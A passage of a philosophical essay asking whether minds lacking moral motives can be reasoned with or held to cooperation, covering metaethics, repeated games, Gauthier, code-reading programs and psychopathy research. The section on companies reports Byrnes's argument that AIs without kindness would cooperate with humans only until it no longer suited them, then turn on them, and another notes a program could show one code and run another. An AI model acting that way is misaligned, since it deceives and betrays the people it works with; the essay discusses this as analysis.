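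Barros separates criticising Caligula's reasoning from trying to change what he does. His actions matter to us because they conflict with our values, and that can justify us in opposing him even if he has made no mistake by his own values. On this view, we can condemn and restrain him, but we have no guarantee that he would change his mind if he thought about it for longer.

### The hope that everyone would agree

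Michael Smith tried to keep that promise in *The Moral Problem* (1994). In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), he explains what he had hoped to show and why he failed. He had proposed that something is desirable in itself if everyone would want it once their desires were beyond rational criticism. To meet that standard, people would have to correct their mistaken beliefs about how to achieve their ends and make their desires as general, coherent and unified as possible.

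Smith needed every possible being with faultless desires to want the same things. Agreement among all actual people would not be enough, because it could be an accident. Even if everybody alive wanted only pleasure, everyone in another possible world might want something else. A single possible Caligula with faultless desires would therefore refute the theory.

Smith expected people's desires to converge as they argued about ethics and changed their minds. He now illustrates the problem with this expectation using two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds reasons to reject them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, and Shcanlon ends up wanting people to follow principles that they could justify to one another. Smith can't say that one of them started from bad premises without already knowing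 what is desirable, which their agreement was supposed to establish. He credits the objection to Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath and accepts that it defeats his original argument. If even Shinger and Shcanlon, who both care about other people, need not converge, there is little reason to expect Caligula to come to share their desires.

Smith now has another argument, which starts from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of things have a built-in standard. A good parasite, for example, feeds successfully off its host. Agents form beliefs and act to satisfy their desires, and an ideal agent would be supremely capable of both. In other papers, Smith argues that such an agent must also want not to interfere with its use of these powers, now or in the future, and that it would be arbitrary not to extend this concern to other agents. He thinks it follows that every reflective being has moral duties.

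But Caligula has a good reason, by his own standards, to treat his future self differently from his victims, because his future self will carry on his project and his victims would end it if they could. The comparison with a parasite is also a problem for Smith, since something can be good of its kind and still live at another's expense. Smith needs to explain why the standard for agents includes any concern for others, which is the same problem Korsgaard tried to solve by appealing to public reasons.

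### Reasons, motives and the amoralist

Bernard Williams thought philosophers should stop looking for a reason that everyone has. In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from their existing motives could lead them to do it. Deliberation can correct false beliefs, so someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink it. Deliberation can also use the imagination, and a person may find that they want something only after picturing it vividly.

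On Williams's view, if Caligula has never really imagined being burned, and would be appalled if he did, he has a reason to stop hurting people. Many cruel people are probably like this. But the consistent Caligula has excellent cognitive empathy and chooses his methods by imagining his victims' pain in detail. Williams's view implies that this Caligula has no reason to stop, and that anyone who tells him otherwise is bluffing.

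John McDowell replied that someone might come to see a reason through something like a conversion, without deliberating from their present motives. That seems possible, but it would not help anyone persuade Caligula as he is now. Such a conversion resembles the new love that Aquinas thought the devil would need.

Williams was willing to call a man who mistreats his wife selfish or brutal even if the man has no reason to be nicer to her. Manne (2011), in *Not by Reasons Alone*, also defends the connection between reasons and desires, and argues that practical reason is not a suitable master concept for ethics. If that is right, we may not need to prove Caligula irrational before we can call him cruel.

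Motivational internalism says that sincere moral judgements move people, whereas Williams's claim is about which reasons people have. Externalists such as David Brink reject motivational internalism because they think we can easily imagine the amoralist, and that asking "Why should I be moral?" would make little sense if we couldn't.

Internalists usually reply that the amoralist's judgements are not sincere. Hare suggested that such a person uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. Smith compared the amoralist to someone blind from birth who has a device that reliably identifies colours. This person could call tomatoes red and lemons yellow without ever making a mistake, yet we might hesitate to say that they fully understood colour words. An externalist can answer that seeing red is obviously part of understanding colours, while nobody has shown that caring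 is part of understanding wrongs. (Whether real people resemble the amoralist is a matter for psychology.)

Smith defends a weaker form of internalism, which says that people who judge an act right are moved to do it unless they are practically irrational. This allows for someone so depressed that they cannot act on what they believe. It would also mean that a Caligula who sincerely judged torture wrong but felt no motivation to avoid it would be irrational, and so not perfectly coherent.

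None of this affects a Caligula who makes no moral judgements of his own and only reports what other people condemn, as an anthropologist might. Even if he did sincerely judge torture wrong, internalism would require only that he feel some reluctance to torture. If that reluctance has a strength of 1 and his wish to hurt people a strength of 100, he still has a little human moral psychology, but it makes no noticeable difference to how he treats his victims.

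### How alien can a mind be?

Everyone in this debate assumes we could recognise Caligula as having a mind. Donald Davidson thought there are limits to how unlike us a recognisable mind can be. If a stranger speaks a language nobody has translated, we can't work out what his words mean without knowing what he believes, and we mostly find out what people believe from their words. Davidson's example is a companion who watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl". (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast is in a slightly different place on each.) The companion may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" differently from us.

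Davidson's solution is to assume that the stranger is mostly right, by our own standards, about the things around us. We can then identify particular mistakes against that background. If someone seemed wrong about everything, we would have no reason to think we had understood them. Davidson extended this principle, which philosophers call charity, to values. He wrote in "Mental Events" (1970) that we should try to find the other person consistent, a believer of truths and "a lover of the good". He also thought that nothing counts as a mind unless someone could in principle interpret it, so on his view a creature whose values were entirely unlike ours would not have a mind.

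The extension to values has some merit. A person who walks into the rain without an umbrella may want to get wet, or may want to stay dry and believe that rain is harmless. The action is the same, so we have to assume something about what people want before we can tell what they believe.

Suppose we see a stranger pulling a lever that gives electric shocks to prisoners. A charitable interpreter might first assume that he wants to help them and thinks the lever relieves their pain. We can test this by letting him hear the screams and read the doctors' reports. If he then pulls the lever less often, he was probably mistaken. If he instead asks the doctors how to make the shocks worse and gives up his dinner to pay for a stronger battery, the charitable explanation becomes very hard to defend. We have learned what he wants by assuming that he sees, hears and reasons much as we do.

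Davidson's own technical work supports this conclusion. He adapted a method devised by Frank Ramsey in the 1920s for measuring beliefs and desires together. First we find a coin such that, whichever two prizes we offer, the stranger does not care which of them goes with heads. He then treats heads and tails as equally likely. Suppose that he is also indifferent between hurting 30 prisoners for certain and tossing the coin to decide whether he hurts 60 or none. If hurting none has a utility of 0 and hurting 60 a utility of 1, then hurting 30 has a utility of

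½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

We can use this scale to measure his confidence in other things. If he is indifferent between hurting 30 people for certain and taking a bet in which he hurts 60 if a new battery works and none if it fails, he thinks the battery has an even chance of working. The method requires him to be fairly consistent, but it works just as well if he hates everyone.

To interpret a stranger, we must therefore agree with him about many ordinary facts and about what follows from what. We must also share some values with him, since he must prefer getting what he wants to missing it and must want something steadily enough for us to detect it. He could meet all these conditions and have no intrinsic concern for anyone. Even Caligula's strangest goal is easy to identify, because he recognizes suffering by the same signs we do.

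We might be unable to interpret creatures that shared much less with us. Thomas Nagel objected to inferring what exists from what we could understand, since there could be minds that human beings are not equipped to recognise. If Nagel is right, Davidson's limit applies to what we can know about other minds and not to which minds can exist.

Davidson's principle of charity may have more force for moral language. If Caligula had a word that he applied to every successful torture, and he praised other people for earning it, we would hesitate to translate it as "morally right". "Satisfying" or "well done" would make better sense of what he said. The principle might then show that Caligula has no moral opinions at all, and he was supposed to be an example of a mind without them.

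## Kant's nation of devils

Caligula's neighbours may be able to deter him from acting cruelly even if nobody can argue him out of his cruelty. In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, a supplement to his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*, Immanuel Kant claimed that a nation of devils could form a state, as long as they were intelligent. He thought a republic could work with selfish citizens, although many people believed it would need citizens like angels. Each devil needs laws in order to survive, but is secretly inclined to exempt himself from them. A well-designed constitution sets these inclinations against one another, so that the devils behave in public as if they did not have them. This lets a devil be a good citizen while remaining a thoroughly bad person.

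Kant's devils are selfish rather than malicious, so they have something to gain from peace, unlike a Voldemort who wants only to make other people miserable. If Kant is right that such devils could live together, minds without moral motives need not lose out in that respect to minds that care about one another.

Suppose a devil gains 2 units by cheating a neighbour, and the police catch one cheat in four. Any fine above 8 then makes cheating unprofitable on average. But the police are devils too, and will let a cheat go for a bribe of 7, which makes cheating profitable again. Kant's remedy is to arrange the selfish powers so that each holds the others in check, much as pirate crews elected a quartermaster to limit the captain. He also expected trade to push states towards peace without any moral motive, because war harms commerce. He was confident that such an arrangement must exist, but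 he did not describe one in enough detail to show that it has no gaps.

### The Foole and the sensible knave

A century and a half earlier, Hobbes started *Leviathan*'s case for peace from the premise that people are roughly equal in power. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Everyone therefore has reason to make peace, which depends on people keeping their covenants, or binding agreements. In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a character Hobbes calls the Foole says there is no such thing as justice. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and sometimes break them, but he thinks it reasonable to break one when doing so benefits him, above all when the prize would put him beyond the power of other people. His main example is seizing a kingdom.

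Hobbes replies that we should judge an act by what the agent could foresee, so a gamble that succeeds may still have been foolish. Nobody can survive alone in a state of war, and allies will not knowingly accept a man who thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. They might accept him by mistake, but he cannot sensibly stake his life on that. Hobbes also argues against seizing a kingdom by rebellion, because most rebellions fail and a successful rebel teaches others to rebel against him.

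This works well against a Foole who announces his policy, but one who keeps it quiet can choose when to cheat. Hume describes such a man, the "sensible knave", in the conclusion of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). The knave agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, and he cheats only when it will add a lot to his fortune and do no great damage to society.

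Hume admits that it would be a little difficult to find an answer that satisfied someone who reasoned like this. He says that an honest man's heart rebels against such a policy, and that even a successful knave has given up a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws". He adds that knaves often come to grief, because someone who means to cheat in moderation eventually meets a temptation he cannot resist. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) treats it as debatable whether this answer is fully satisfactory. It certainly fails for a devil, because a mind without guilt would feel no aversion to cheating, and one with coherent goals could cheat in moderation without getting carried away.

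Hume also suggests that a man with full power to choose his own desires would choose benevolence. Kindness feels pleasant whatever our luck, he says, and it wins us goodwill, whereas people resent our success in pursuing money or power. If he is right, selfish goals are not reflectively stable. His argument may be a good one for a person who wants above all to be happy, but a knave who wants land will judge any new desire by how much land it would bring him. He might choose to seem benevolent, or even to feel benevolent some of the time, if that helped him get land.

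### How long the devils expect to know each other

Hume had also described two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each would gain if they helped each other with the harvest. But the one whose corn ripens second knows that his neighbour, once helped, will have no reason to return the favour, so both work alone and lose part of their crops. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), this is a version of a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950. In the usual form, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a devil's position looks like this:

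| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Devil cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Devil defects | 5 | 1 |

The devil gets more by defecting, whatever the partner does. The partner is in the same position, so they both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repeating the game changes this, because each can now punish the other. Suppose both devils adopt a policy of permanent retaliation, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for ever. Let d be the discount factor, the weight that a devil gives to the next round compared with this one. We can think of it as impatience, or as the chance that there will be a next round at all. The two options are then worth:

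Cooperate for ever: 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)

Defect now: 5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d)

Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so

d ≥ 0.5

Both options are worth 6 at 0.5, but at 0.9 cooperation is worth 30 and defection only 14. The devil gains nothing by waiting to defect later, because he will face the same comparison in every round. The threat is also credible, since the best reply to someone who will always defect is to defect.

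If the devils meet only once, d is zero and they defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a suggestion that customers tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones for this reason.

A known last round does more damage to cooperation. If the devils know that they will meet exactly 100 times, both will defect in round 100, because neither can be punished afterwards. Cooperating in round 99 therefore can't be rewarded in round 100, so they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect from the start. Cooperation also fails if they don't know exactly when they will last meet but can work out a day after which their remaining future together will be too short to matter.

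Human players rarely behave like this. In long games of fixed length, they tend to cooperate until the last few rounds. One explanation is that they are not certain of each other's rationality, and even a small chance that the partner will reward cooperation can make it worth cooperating until near the end. Kant required his devils to be intelligent, but if they were perfectly rational and certain of one another's rationality, they might fail to keep a peace that slightly less rational or less certain devils could maintain.

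Secrecy helps Hume's knave, and we can work out by how much. Defecting against a cooperative partner brings an extra 2 at once, and if the partner finds out, it costs 2 in every later round. If the chance of discovery is q, honesty pays when

q × 2d/(1 − d) ≥ 2

which means that

q ≥ (1 − d)/d

With a discount factor of 0.9, the knave will cheat unless the chance of discovery is above one in nine. With a discount factor of 0.5, he will cheat unless discovery is certain.

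A selfish devil who believed in an all-seeing judge and a life after death would have reason to behave well in all these cases, because no act would be secret and no meeting would be the last. Hobbes's Foole, however, privately denies that God exists, and Hobbes answers him by appealing to consequences in this life.

Even when devils expect to deal with each other for a long time and can see everything the others do, repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two devils who always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither would gain by changing alone. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which computer programs, which have no feelings, played the game repeatedly. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. In the first tournament, the eight programs that were never the first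 to defect took the top eight places. But a program's success depends heavily on the other entrants. When organisers closely replicated Axelrod's tournament about twenty years later, Tit for Tat came fourteenth out of fifty.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier wanted to show that a selfish agent could have reason to keep an agreement even when nobody could punish a breach. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever benefits it most at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those it expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. If everyone could see each other's dispositions, two constrained maximisers would score 3 each, while a straightforward maximiser would score only 1 because nobody would cooperate with it. A selfish agent that could choose its disposition would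 therefore choose to be a constrained maximiser.

In practice we can read one another only imperfectly. Let c be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and e the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools one of them. In all other cases both sides defect and get 1. Using the same payoffs as before, the average results are:

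Constrained maximiser: 1 + 2cp − (1 − c)e

Straightforward maximiser: 1 + 4ce

The constrained maximiser gains 2 over mutual defection when it finds a partner and loses 1 when someone fools it. The straightforward maximiser gains 4 whenever it fools someone. Constraint is the better choice when

p/e > 2 + (1 − c)/(2c)

| Share of constrained maximisers | Recognition must be more likely than being fooled by a factor of |
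|---|---|
| 90% | 2.06 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 6.5 |
| 1% | 51.5 |

Suppose that half the population are constrained maximisers, who recognise one another 80% of the time, and the rest are cheats. If the cheats fool them 20% of the time, constrained maximisers get an average payoff of 1.7 and cheats get 1.4. If the rate rises to 40%, the averages are 1.6 and 1.8. A trustworthy society is therefore easier to maintain than to start, and cheats benefit from learning to look sincere.

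Franssen (1994) refines this kind of calculation in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* but finds a flaw in Gauthier's use of it. Gauthier's argument works for a single rational agent entering a population that simply follows rules. If everyone chooses a disposition strategically, the newcomer cannot treat the others' dispositions as fixed.

Another objection is that once my partner has cooperated, I would do better to defect, so I seem to have no reason to carry out my earlier intention to cooperate. Gauthier thinks that if a disposition is rational to have, it is rational to act on. A critic can reply that he has shown only that being a little irrational is sometimes beneficial. Sugden shows in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that Gauthier's view is at least consistent. If payoffs record what players would prefer when choosing outcomes on their own, they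 leave open how rational players should act together.

Sugden compares constrained maximisation with team reasoning, in which players ask "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do?" Two footballers, for example, must both go left or both go right, with no time to speak. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both go left, an 11% chance if both go right and no chance if they split up. Right is obviously better, but standard theory gives each player a reason to go right only if he expects the other to do so. Both want to score, so selfishness doesn't cause the problem, and even Kant's angels would need a way to solve it.

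Nothing seems to prevent a mind from working by constrained maximisation, and for the devils that possibility matters more than whether we call it rational. Such a mind would keep its word even when no one could discover a breach, unlike the business partner who keeps honest books only because fraud would be ruinous if discovered. Its reliability would resemble a conscience, but it would come from a calculation about what sort of agent others will bargain with.

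### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs can be much easier to read than people. Suppose two players each submit a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's source code before it moves. Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes the simplest cooperative example, CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate, and changing either copy would only make the other defect.

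This kind of cooperation is fragile. Andrew Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding an irrelevant comment to the code of one copy would make the other defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent to predict its move. But if the opponent does the same, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

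FairBot avoids this by searching for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If its mathematics is sound, nobody can exploit it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 about formal systems strong enough to do arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, then it can prove S. Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B that the second cooperates with the first.

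1. If there is a proof of A, then B is true, because the second FairBot will find the proof and cooperate.
2. If there is a proof of B, then A is true, for the same reason.
3. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each, so if "A and B" has a proof, then A and B are both true.
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" therefore does have a proof.
5. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The two programs don't have to share any code or even be written in the same language, but they do need enough time to find the proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same argument to show that a pair of FairBots is in equilibrium.

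Barasz and colleagues have one complaint about FairBot, which is that it cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. They regard this as a waste, since CooperateBot would cooperate anyway. Their improved program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. The results, with the same payoffs as before, are:

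| Program | Against a copy of itself | Against FairBot | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

None of these programs contains anything like concern for its opponent. FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate without repeated play, enforcement or reputation, which answers the Foole in the cases where Hobbes's reply was weakest. But this requires a guarantee that the code each program reads is the code that will run, and a devil would have good reason to display one program and run another. PrudentBot also gets its highest payoff by exploiting the one program that always cooperates.

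### Superrationality

Some people think that two agents can cooperate even if neither can read the other's code or punish it. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two fully rational players in the same situation must reach the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. Either both would then cooperate and get 3 each, or both would defect and get 1 each, so each should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later called this reasoning superrationality.

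The argument does not need perfect copies. Let r be the chance that the other player makes the same choice as I do. Cooperating is then worth 3r on average, and defecting is worth

r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r

Cooperating is better when r is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Critics say that this confuses evidence with influence. My choice may be evidence of what the other player will do, but it does not affect what they do, and I would get more by defecting either way. Philosophers who think we should consider only what our choices cause therefore recommend defection even against an exact replica, while those who count our choices as evidence recommend cooperation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, both views still have committed supporters. Superrationality could therefore unite a nation of devils only if they thought alike and accepted this disputed reasoning.

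In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld extends the idea to minds that will never meet. He argues that a large enough universe probably contains many agents who reason much as we do but want different things. If I give some weight to their goals, that is evidence that they give some weight to mine.

Suppose a devil wants as many statues as possible to exist anywhere. He can build 10 statues, or share by building 8 and planting a garden. Far away, a mind that loves gardens has a matching choice, and can share by building 5 statues and making slightly fewer gardens. If r is again the chance that they choose alike, the devil can expect 8 + 5r statues if he shares and 10 + 5(1 − r) if he doesn't, so sharing is better for him when r is above 0.7. He needs no affection for gardeners, but he must want statues that he will never see, because a devil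 who wants only his own comfort has nothing to gain from a distant partner.

Critch's essay *Acausal normalcy* (2023) discusses the norms that might emerge from such reasoning. "Acausal" here means that the agents do not affect one another and can only work out what the others would do. Critch expects very advanced minds to spend less effort on strange one-to-one bargains than on working out norms that a wide range of minds would accept, and he thinks respect for boundaries is a promising candidate. Nick Bostrom makes a related proposal in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). He thinks there may be a "cosmic host", made up of the most powerful beings or civilisations in existence, whose preferences and agreements set norms on the largest scale. He suggests that humanity should try to build AI that would get on well with such a host.

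These proposals might give even a devil a reason to follow rules. They are much more speculative than the arithmetic of repeated games, because nobody knows whether such minds exist, what they want, or how closely our decisions match theirs. The resulting norms would reflect what the participants want, so two distant Caligulas who reasoned the same way could cooperate superrationally to increase suffering on both planets.

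### Companies that do not care

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, uses the more familiar example of companies. In *Response to nostalgebraist*, he answers a pseudonymous blogger who could not imagine brilliant machines, each with some inane goal, failing to notice a better way than constantly undercutting one another. Byrnes agrees that they would notice, but thinks they could cooperate without becoming kind, as companies do all the time. Companies do not value one another's profits as ends in themselves, yet they sign detailed contracts, put money in escrow, inspect each other's audited accounts and ask around about a possible partner's record.

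Byrnes concedes that real concern would have advantages. Partners who cared about each other's profits to the right degree would not need to call their lawyers whenever something changed. But even if an arrangement would be better for everyone, they may be unable to reach it if nobody gains by moving towards it alone. He also thinks advanced AIs might find substitutes, such as jointly designing a successor that both are willing to give their resources to.

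One weakness of the example is that companies consist of people. Judges, auditors and accountants have consciences, or at least reputations among people who have consciences. Byrnes notes that he is thinking of large American businesses, which can rely on a long history of fair contract enforcement. In countries without that history, people setting up a joint venture first share drinks and meet each other's families. This suggests that human warmth makes up for weak institutions, and a nation of devils would have to build its institutions without it. Companies show that partners can cooperate without caring about each other, but not that a whole society could manage without anyone who cares.

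Byrnes concludes that AIs with no built-in kindness would work with humans while it suited them and then "stab humans in the back as soon as the situation changes". We would expect this from the earlier calculations if one side no longer needed the other.

### Those who cannot retaliate

Hume, in *Of Justice*, imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks the "laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us and they could have no property. They would have to give up whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would protect them.

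Hume says this is plainly our situation with animals. He adds that Europeans' great superiority over the Indians tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position, and that they threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. So the strong can also be wrong about who falls outside the scope of justice, and they have an obvious motive to be.

The repeated game shows how justice gives out as power becomes unequal. Let P be what the stronger side gets each round once relations have broken down. In the original game P was 1. Permanent retaliation now restrains the stronger side only if

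d ≥ 2/(5 − P)

| What the stronger side gets after a breakdown | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 or more | None below 1 is enough |

If the stronger side gets a payoff of at least 3 from open conflict, the weaker side has nothing to threaten it with, however long they expect to live together. Hobbes avoided this problem by assuming that even the weakest can kill the strongest. His Foole saw that someone could win a prize so large that this assumption no longer holds. Kant's constitution would therefore have to stop any devil from becoming that powerful.

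Gauthier's theory does not help the weak either, since a constrained maximiser has no reason to restrain itself when dealing with someone who has nothing to offer. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Oesterheld's distant traders have reason to help only minds whose decisions match their own, and a hen makes no such decisions.

Contract-based ethics, which derives moral rules from what people would agree to, can still include a mind that feels nothing for anyone, which is difficult for an ethics based on sympathy. Such a mind can make promises, earn trust and have claims of its own. Hobbes even insists that we must keep our agreements with people who habitually break theirs. He argues that if their character is reason enough to break an agreement with them, it was reason enough not to make one.

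This kind of ethics needs a further premise to protect infants, animals and people too ill to bargain. The simplest is that somebody powerful cares about them and makes their safety a condition of cooperating. Laws against cruelty to animals, for example, exist because enough voters care about animals. In a society of pure devils, nobody would care about those who can't bargain.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls offered another premise, that people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it, so each must consider the position of the worst off. But a devil who knows he is strong can ask why he should pretend not to know it. People who accept Rawls's condition do so because it seems fair, and a devil has no sense of fairness.

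Devils who are uncertain about their own future have a selfish version of the same reason. Suppose that a hospital for the weak would take 1 unit from a strong devil if he stayed strong and save him 20 if he became weak, and that he has a 10% chance of becoming weak. He expects to gain 2 and lose 0.9, so he votes for the hospital. He would withdraw his support as soon as he was sure of staying strong, and he never had a selfish reason to protect animals, since he will not become one.

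## People with psychopathy

Kant's devils are imaginary, so he could give them whatever minds his argument needed. The real people most like them are people with psychopathy, who reportedly feel little empathy or remorse. If some of them also have coherent goals, then a mind without human moral psychology is not merely hypothetical.

The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley popularised the modern idea of psychopathy in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). He described patients who felt no remorse and could not love anyone, but who were charming, seemed intelligent and had no delusions (summarised in Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, 2021). Cleckley thought that some people like this might never commit a crime. In 1991 the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare published the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, which became the standard test.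 An assessor interviews the person, reads their records and gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 20 items. A total of 30 or more out of 40 usually counts as psychopathy, and some researchers use 25 as the threshold for a milder form.

Hare developed the checklist with prisoners and gave criminal behaviour more weight than Cleckley had, including items for juvenile delinquency and revoked parole. Other items cover impulsivity and a lack of realistic long-term goals, so a high score partly reflects disorganisation. Only eight items concern manner and feeling: glib charm, an inflated sense of self-worth, lying, manipulation, lack of remorse, shallow emotion, callousness and refusal to accept responsibility. The total score therefore corresponds only loosely to a mind with fully coherent goals and no human moral psychology.

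| Imaginary person | Items on which they score nothing | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| A ruthless planner who stays out of trouble | The twelve that do not concern manner or feeling | 16 |
| A ruthless criminal with patience and self-control | Boredom, poor self-control, lack of goals, impulsivity, irresponsibility | 30 |
| A reckless criminal with a normal conscience | Lack of remorse, shallow emotion, callousness, refusal to accept responsibility | 32 |

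The ruthless planner falls far short of a diagnosis of psychopathy, while someone with a conscience could in principle receive one. Such extreme profiles must be rare because the traits tend to occur together, but a person's score does not establish whether they have moral motives.

Sanz-García and colleagues combined 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prison and estimated that 4.5% had psychopathy. Studies that used Hare's checklist or a version of it gave only 1.2%, with a margin of error from 0 to 3.7%. Among prisoners, the figures are usually 15–25% of men and 10–12% of women. Most of the evidence covered in the review suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree, so any cut-off is partly a convention.

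### Empathy on request

In 2013 Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people while they watched videos of hands, including hands being hurt. The researchers also did similar things to the participants' own hands. In the comparison group, watching activated some of the same brain regions as the experience itself. This overlap was much smaller in the offenders. But when the researchers told everyone to feel with the people in the videos, the difference between the groups shrank considerably. In The Scientist's *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize*, Keysers concluded that people with psychopathy "have a switch to turn [empathy] on and off", and that it seems to be off by default.

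*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls this reading somewhat speculative because it rests on brain activity alone. A larger study, *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (2013), also points the other way. Decety, Chen and colleagues scanned 121 male prisoners as they looked at pictures of injuries. The 37 men who scored 30 or more responded much as expected when they imagined the injury happening to themselves, but not when they imagined it happening to someone else. The low-scoring group had scores of 20 or less, so it could have included the ruthless planner. Imagining another person's pain may also not be the same task as trying to feel it. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that most earlier experiments only asked people to look at pictures, so they could not distinguish an inability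 to respond from a lack of attention or interest.

The evidence on cognitive empathy is mixed. In some laboratory tasks, prisoners who score high for psychopathy make more mistakes about what another person feels. But PsyPost's *Psychopathic traits are linked to a lack of physical and emotional connection* reports a study of face-to-face conversations in which people with more psychopathic traits judged their partners' emotions as accurately as anyone else. Those who were impulsive and self-centred were less likely to feel the same emotions as their partners.

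Brain scans can also seem stronger evidence than they are. *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role* found that six out of seven studies of responses to emotional faces linked psychopathy to reduced brain activity. In *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a well-known critic of the diagnosis, counted individual results instead. Across 38 studies of brain structure, 64% of the 791 reported effects were null, but in 45 review articles the average share of null results was only 9%. The two papers cover different kinds of scan, but the way they count matters too. A study that finds a difference in one brain region and none in nine others would count as one positive study by the first method, but as one positive result and nine null results by the second.

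If Meffert and colleagues are right, the offenders with psychopathy they studied are capable of affective empathy but seldom use it. That would explain a good deal of cruelty, but it would also make these men poor examples of minds without human moral psychology.

### Knowing that something is wrong

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked ten psychopathic patients in British secure hospitals about two kinds of wrongdoing. Most people, including young children, think that hitting someone is wrong even if a teacher allows it, but that talking in class is wrong only because the teacher forbids it. Surprisingly, Blair's patients treated both kinds as wrong whatever the authorities said. Blair suspected they were trying to look reformed.

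In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni and colleagues (2012) gave 109 prisoners a list of offences and told them that exactly half were moral wrongs, so that calling everything wrong would no longer make a good impression. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the list, but higher scores on the items about emotional coldness did predict worse results. *Psychopaths and blame* objects that the hint made the task easier. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the answers, so clever prisoners may have worked out how other people use the word "moral".

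Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 27 samples totalling 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This means the two share about 2% of their variation (0.14 squared). The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

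Even the 2% may overstate the problem. Many of the studies used dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway train from killing five people, and the analysis counted willingness to push him as the unusual answer. But a sincere utilitarian would give the same answer out of concern for the five.

Studies of what people care about are more revealing. In a separate analysis of 4,294 people, Marshall and colleagues found that those with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26) and to fairness (−0.17). In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students said both whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with higher psychopathy scores were more willing to sacrifice someone for the greater good, but did not differ in whether they judged it acceptable. In *Psychopathic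 traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness*, one player entrusted money to another, who decided how much to return. Players with more psychopathic traits expected to feel less guilt about returning less (−0.33), and those who scored higher on one of the psychopathy test's two main factors returned less (−0.26).

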